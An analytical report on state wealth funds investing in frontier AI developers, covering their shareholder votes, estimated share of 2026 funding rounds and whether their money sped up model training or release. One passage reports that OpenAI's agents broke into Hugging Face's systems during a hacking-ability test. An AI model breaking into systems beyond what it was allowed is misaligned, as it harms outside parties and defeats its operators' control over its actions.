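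The fund's votes are harder to reconcile with these statements. NRK, Norway's public broadcaster, examined the fund's votes on nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies since 2013. It concluded that the fund had repeatedly voted against proposals that seemed to match its own expectations, particularly when the company's board opposed them. According to *Å ikke velge er også et valg*, a Digi.no commentary on the review, the fund had opposed requests for information about ethics and risk in AI several times.

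MojaNorwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026) reports, citing NRK, that the fund supported 89.8% of board proposals and opposed 54.6% of shareholder proposals. It voted more than 400 times against proposals on climate, privacy or children's safety online, including one at Google and one at Apple that asked for more openness about child safety.

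Smith Ihenacho answered that boards know their companies best and that shareholders' proposals are often too detailed or serve particular groups. The fund prefers to raise concerns in private meetings. In an earlier dispute over climate votes, it said it considered how much an issue mattered to the company, how broad the proposal was, and how far it dictated what managers should do. The fund therefore often rejected proposals whose wording matched its own expectations, according to TRT World's *Norway's $1.8T wealth fund falls short on climate ambitions*. The fund backed 31% of shareholders' sustainability proposals in the first half of 2024.

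This defence may be right about many individual proposals. A badly written request for a report on AI risk could waste engineers' time without making anyone safer. But information is one of the mildest things a shareholder can ask for. The commentary on Digi.no argues that private dialogue loses much of its effect without votes to show that the owner is serious. Outsiders can see that the fund often sides with the board in public, but they can't check what it achieves in its meetings.

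In June 2026, Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported a campaign to make Alphabet explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors managing $1.15 trillion were behind the campaign. This is the clearest case of a state shareholder pressing a frontier developer over how people use its AI, but it concerned oversight of customers, not how Alphabet tests its models or when it releases them. Alphabet's founders also hold a majority of its votes, so other shareholders can embarrass the company but can't force it to comply.

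The fund can be blunter about money. It planned to vote against Elon Musk's $1 trillion pay package at Tesla's meeting on 3 December 2026, as it had before, according to The News International's *Norway’s wealth fund set to vote against Musk’s Tesla pay package again* (2026). It wanted more openness about his total pay and a commercial reason for every benefit. Pay comes out of shareholders' money, whereas most of the losses from an AI accident would fall on other people. That probably explains the fund's restraint on AI safety better than fear of a powerful chief executive does, since the fund is willing to oppose Musk in public.

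### The funds that own the developers

MGX has made the most direct claim that its money supports safety. Varghese reported that when MGX joined Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, it said part of the benefit would go to research on safety and interpretability. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its answers.

Money from a share sale goes into the company's general funds, which managers can spend on research, chips or salaries. At the end of June, Anthropic still had most of the money it had ever raised, so something other than cash, such as a shortage of researchers or its managers' priorities, limited its spending on safety research that summer. The claim would be stronger if MGX had required a set amount of safety work in return for its investment, but it has announced no such condition.

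Temasek has explained its AI stakes in financial terms, but GIC also cited Anthropic's emphasis on responsible development. GIC may prefer careful companies, in which case its investment might reward Anthropic for caution even if GIC never intervenes. Or it may expect business customers to pay more for a model they trust.

Two episodes in 2026 gave state shareholders a reason to speak up. In January, users of xAI's Grok were producing sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia, acting as regulators, temporarily blocked the service. xAI announced its $20 billion funding round the same month. MGX and QIA were among the investors, though they may have committed their money before the scandal broke.

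In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused some of its training. MGX's board reviewed its investments in October. Varghese's short news report of the meeting mentions strong revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic and their preparations to go public. The report isn't a full record, and directors could also have discussed the breach.

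It isn't clear whether any state shareholder raised these events with the companies, and public silence would be weak evidence that none did. Investors usually complain in private, partly because a public complaint would lower the value of their shares. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a fund complained, and that one complaint in ten becomes public, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 28%. Silence is better evidence that a fund didn't take stronger measures, such as selling a large stake or campaigning publicly against a listed company, because these are hard to hide.

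A fund's share purchases are also easier to observe than its private talks with a company. MGX reportedly bought more OpenAI shares in early November, less than four months after the breach. OpenAI had already cut its fundraising target because other investors were losing interest, so a fund that wanted stricter testing was in an unusually good position to ask for it. MGX may have asked, or it may have been satisfied with the pauses, but only the purchase is publicly known.

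## Whether state money speeds up development and release

A state fund's money speeds up an AI company only if a lack of money was slowing the company down and nobody else would have provided it. Anthropic had so much unspent cash in 2026 that money from its state investors probably did little to speed it up that year. OpenAI loses far more money, and investors from the United Arab Emirates were reportedly the largest buyers in its November funding round, so state money could have sped it up more.

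### From share purchase to release

When a fund buys new shares, the company can use the cash to rent more chips. With more chips, it can start a large training run sooner or run more experiments at once. It may then have a better model to sell, and investors who paid a high price for their shares will want the company to start selling it soon.

If a state-backed fund buys existing shares from an employee or an early investor, the money goes to the seller rather than the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that PitchBook, which tracks private investment, lists some buyers of existing shares as investors in Anthropic and OpenAI.

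OpenAI's $40 billion funding round of March 2025 is one of the clearer links between selling shares and buying chips. About $18 billion was meant for Stargate, the company's data-centre venture, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*. But SoftBank, a private investor, supplied $30 billion of the round, enough to cover the Stargate portion by itself.

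Developers also get a lot of computing power that their own shareholders don't pay for. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, announced that it was raising $20 billion in stock and debt in November 2026, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. A separate company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If a state fund had not invested, lenders and suppliers could have covered some of the shortfall.

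New money also takes time to become computing power. The same article describes a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky that Anthropic leased by July 2026 and will receive in stages during 2027 and 2028. Money that arrives in November can pay for chips that are already running, if another customer gives them up, but it can't get a new data centre built that winter.

### How much of the money comes from states

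State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to Global SWF figures in Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala invested $12.9 billion of this, the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion and QIA $4 billion. Most of the $66 billion went to the United States, according to a report by the accounting firm PwC summarised in VCCircle's *Public funds ploughing cash into AI will ‘own’ megatrends shaping economy*.

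AI companies raised $416.6 billion in roughly the first half of 2026, nearly double the 2025 amount, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom reported by NDTV. That puts the 2025 total at about $210 billion, and state investment in "digitalisation" equals 31% of it. The states' share of funding for AI developers is almost certainly lower, because "digitalisation" can include data centres and ordinary software businesses that Dealroom wouldn't count as AI companies.

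Double counting makes such totals even less reliable. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026 included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so adding up every announcement counts that money twice. The same can happen if one database lists a purchase under MGX and another lists it under Mubadala, which co-founded MGX. MGX also invests money from private outside investors, so only part of what it spends comes from a state.

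State investment in the leading American developers is better estimated from individual funding rounds. Most state investors don't disclose how much they put in, so the estimates below assume $0.5 billion for each undisclosed purchase in the low case and $3 billion in the high case, which is what HUMAIN paid for its xAI shares.

The low case also uses $6 billion for MGX's two purchases of Anthropic shares in private rounds, a figure based on the $20 billion gain that MGX reported. A dollar invested in February was worth about four dollars at the close of Anthropic's first trading day. MGX must therefore have invested at least $6 billion to gain $20 billion, unless it also owned older, cheaper shares.

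**Estimated state money in selected funding rounds**

| Rounds | Total raised | State money, low | State money, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025; Anthropic, September 2025 | $53 billion | $1 billion (2%) | $6 billion (11%) |
| xAI, January 2026 | $20 billion | $4 billion (20%) | $9 billion (45%) |
| Anthropic, February and May 2026 | $95 billion | $9 billion (9%) | $24 billion (25%) |
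| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $1 billion (1%) | $6 billion (5%) |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $15 billion | $2 billion (13%) | $10 billion (67%) |
| **All 2026 rounds above** | **$252 billion** | **$16 billion (6%)** | **$49 billion (19%)** |

States therefore supplied between a sixteenth and a fifth of the money in these 2026 rounds. The real share could be higher if some state investors stayed anonymous, and would be lower if the table left out money that companies had only promised. OpenAI's $122 billion was committed capital, and Exame's *OpenAI negocia até US$ 30 bilhões com investidores dos Emirados* (2026) warns against treating all of it as already paid.

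### A worked example: OpenAI's March round

The state share of a round measures how much states put in, but not how much more the company raised because of them. A simple formula for that is:

extra money = state money × (1 − share that private investors would have replaced)

Two state investors, MGX and reportedly Temasek, joined OpenAI's March round. Their money could have given OpenAI between $100 million and $6 billion more than it would otherwise have raised. The low figure applies if they invested $1 billion together and private investors would have replaced 90% of it at a similar price. The high figure applies if they invested $6 billion and private investors would have replaced none of it.

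According to Interfax-Ukraine, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter, which is about $111 million a day. At that rate, the extra money would have covered less than one day of losses in the low case and about eight weeks in the high case.

The low case seems closer to the truth. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion to the round, so they could have replaced $5.5 billion by each investing 5% more. They may not have done so at the same price, but OpenAI would not have had to find a new kind of investor.

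OpenAI could have trained the same models in 2026 with $6 billion less, so covering eight weeks of losses doesn't mean that its next model arrived eight weeks sooner. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the round was still worth $87 billion, enough to cover losses at the second-quarter rate for about two years. With $6 billion less, OpenAI would have run short of money earlier, perhaps in 2028. It might also have signed fewer long contracts for chips, which is probably how a smaller round would have slowed it down.

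### Anthropic's unspent cash

Published figures for Anthropic's finances look contradictory because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $141.1 billion | Capital raised by 30 June 2026 |
| $112.4 billion | Cash and cash equivalents on 30 June |
| $131.7 billion | The same cash plus $19.3 billion of short-term investments |
| $131.8 billion | Cash and short-term investments at the end of September |
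| $126.8 billion | Capital that PitchBook described as "deployed" |
| $132.9 billion | Accumulated accounting losses |

The June figures come from the prospectus, as thezvi quotes it. They imply that Anthropic had used only $9.4 billion of its investors' money since its founding, because customers had paid for most of its spending. When PitchBook (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion, it must have meant money that investors had put into the company, because Anthropic couldn't have spent that much and still had $131.7 billion left.

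Most of Anthropic's accounting losses aren't spending either. The company raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the noteholders, and accountants record that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Such changes made up $94.3 billion of the $104 billion loss in the first nine months of 2026, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

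If the state funds had stayed out of Anthropic's two private rounds in 2026 and nobody had replaced them, Anthropic would still have had about $108 billion at the end of June. This assumes the funds invested $24 billion, the high estimate. The remaining $108 billion is more than 11 times the investor money Anthropic had used in its whole history, and enough to pay the roughly $70 billion in computing commitments due within a year. Losing the state funds' money therefore probably would not have delayed any training run.

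Even unspent cash can help Anthropic by reassuring the companies that build for it. A landlord or lender will agree to a 20-year contract more readily if the tenant has a large bank balance. State money may have helped Anthropic sign such contracts sooner. But Broadcom's guarantee covers most of the $35 billion chip debt, which suggests that the lenders in that deal wanted more than Anthropic's promise to pay.

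State money probably had a better chance of speeding up Anthropic in September 2025, when QIA and GIC bought shares. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing that year and had only $4.6 billion in revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. At that rate, $1 billion paid for seven weeks of computing. In a July 2025 memo, Dario Amodei argued that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without Gulf money. His argument was therefore more reasonable at the time than it looks from the 2026 accounts. Private investors might still have filled the gap, since QIA and GIC were only two of the buyers.

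When Anthropic listed, private demand exceeded what it had planned to sell. It sold far more shares than intended, at a price above the target range of $70 to $78, according to WGCU. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion of the $81.3 billion from the public offering, according to Hindustan Times, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold. After that, a state fund could not realistically speed Anthropic up just by buying its shares.

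### OpenAI's November round

OpenAI's autumn fundraising is a better test of whether states keep investing when private investors become cautious. It began at the end of September with a target of at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Early in October, several UAE funds, including MGX, were discussing investing up to $10 billion in total, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI洽谈阿联酋资本参与300亿美元融资* (2026). OpenAI had no lead investor to negotiate with and offered everyone a fixed price.

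An index of chipmakers' shares then lost $1.6 trillion in value in under two weeks, and several AI infrastructure companies withdrew or paused their listings, according to EnterpriseAM's *THIS MORNING* (2026). OpenAI cut its valuation by 11%, to $1.25 trillion, and its target to at most $20 billion.

At the end of October, UAE investors were still expected to anchor the round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026). now財經's *阿聯酋成為OpenAI新一輪集資計劃最大投資者* (2026) reported that the UAE group had committed billions, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. SoftBank joined MGX in the first $11 billion, according to a Reuters report on CNA, and the round had reached $15 billion by 12 November.

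If the UAE group invested between $2 billion and $10 billion, it supplied between 13% and 67% of the round. In the March round, investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had supplied less than 10% in total, so the Emirati share very probably rose as private demand fell.

The Emirati investors did not, however, prevent OpenAI's price from falling or the round from raising only half its target, although funds with Abu Dhabi's wealth could have made up the difference. They behaved like large investors who thought the company was a good investment at $1.25 trillion, though the possible deal for computing capacity from the UAE may have given them another reason to stay. Private investors would find that capacity harder to replace than money, because it depends on the country's electricity and land.

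Private money for AI was also plentiful in November. Coatue and the fund manager T. Rowe Price contributed to OpenAI's first $11 billion, and the venture firms Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz joined the wider round, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Less than two weeks after the first $11 billion arrived, Anthropic raised $107 billion from mostly private investors, though some of them may have invested because they preferred Anthropic to OpenAI.

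OpenAI could probably have attracted more private money by lowering its valuation further. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, $15 billion buys 1.19% of the company, compared with 1.48% at $1 trillion. If losing the UAE as an investor had forced OpenAI to accept the lower valuation, its existing shareholders would have given up another 0.29% of the company, but OpenAI would have had the same amount of cash to spend on chips.

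If nobody had replaced the UAE money at any price, OpenAI would have gone without enough to cover between two and a half and 12 weeks of operating losses at the third-quarter rate. But it doesn't seem to have been close to running out of money. Investors approached OpenAI in September, according to Interfax's *OpenAI близка к привлечению $30 млрд, основные инвесторы будут из ОАЭ*, and *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites sources who called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock-market listing. CNBC's David Faber, however, said OpenAI keeps raising money because it burns so much of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

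The November round is fairly good evidence that Abu Dhabi will keep buying through a bad month, but weaker evidence that its money sped up OpenAI's work. A year-long downturn in which private investors refused to buy at almost any price would be a much harder test.

### Start-ups with government and private investors

Research on ordinary start-ups gives more reason to think that government money adds to private money instead of replacing it. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies around the world that had government-backed venture investors, private ones or both. Companies with both kinds raised more in total than companies with only private investors, and much more than those with only government-backed ones.

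The study also looked at whole markets, because a company could gain from government money while private investors moved elsewhere. Markets with more government-backed venture capital had more venture funding per company and more funded companies. Companies with mixed funding were also more likely to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer, which the study attributes largely to the extra money they had raised.

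The comparison applies only partly to frontier AI. Young companies often struggle to raise money because investors know little about them, so a government-backed investor can provide money they lack or persuade others that the company is sound. The Chinese evidence on private investors following government funds fits this pattern. But OpenAI was already well known by 2026, so investors didn't need Abu Dhabi's backing to bring it to their attention.

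A large early commitment can still encourage others when markets are nervous. BlackRock, the American asset manager, discussed investing alongside the UAE group in October, according to 金融界. If the Emirati commitment brought in private investors who would otherwise have stayed out, the formula above understates its effect. There are no published reports that this happened.

Listing or selling a company is a financial success, but it doesn't mean the company finished a product sooner. The study doesn't show whether a developer with a state investor trains its next model earlier or spends less time testing it. It does support the claim that state money can increase the total invested in a company, particularly a young developer such as Mistral in 2023, when Bpifrance first invested.

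### Pressure to earn revenue

Investors who expect fast growth can also make a company hurry. Anthropic's revenue rose 45%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third. EnterpriseAM reports that these results disappointed investors, and some of Anthropic's backers argued for a lower price at its listing. That kind of pressure gives a company a strong reason to release its next model quickly.

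State investors add to the pressure to grow when they help push up a company's share price, because a higher valuation needs more revenue to justify it. But private investors set similar expectations, and Anthropic's public shareholders can now sell whenever they dislike its results. There is no sign that MGX, GIC or QIA has asked for faster growth than other investors have.

State money may even have reduced the pressure on OpenAI for a while. The company put off its listing to concentrate on AI safety, according to 金融界. The November money made it easier to wait, and a private company doesn't have to publish quarterly results. This may only have postponed the pressure, since investors who bought at a $1.25 trillion valuation will want a higher price when OpenAI lists.

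OpenAI staged the launch of GPT-5.6 after a request from the US government, and nothing suggests that a shortage of cash contributed. If a model is ready but officials are worried about its security, another few billion dollars from a shareholder won't speed up the release much.
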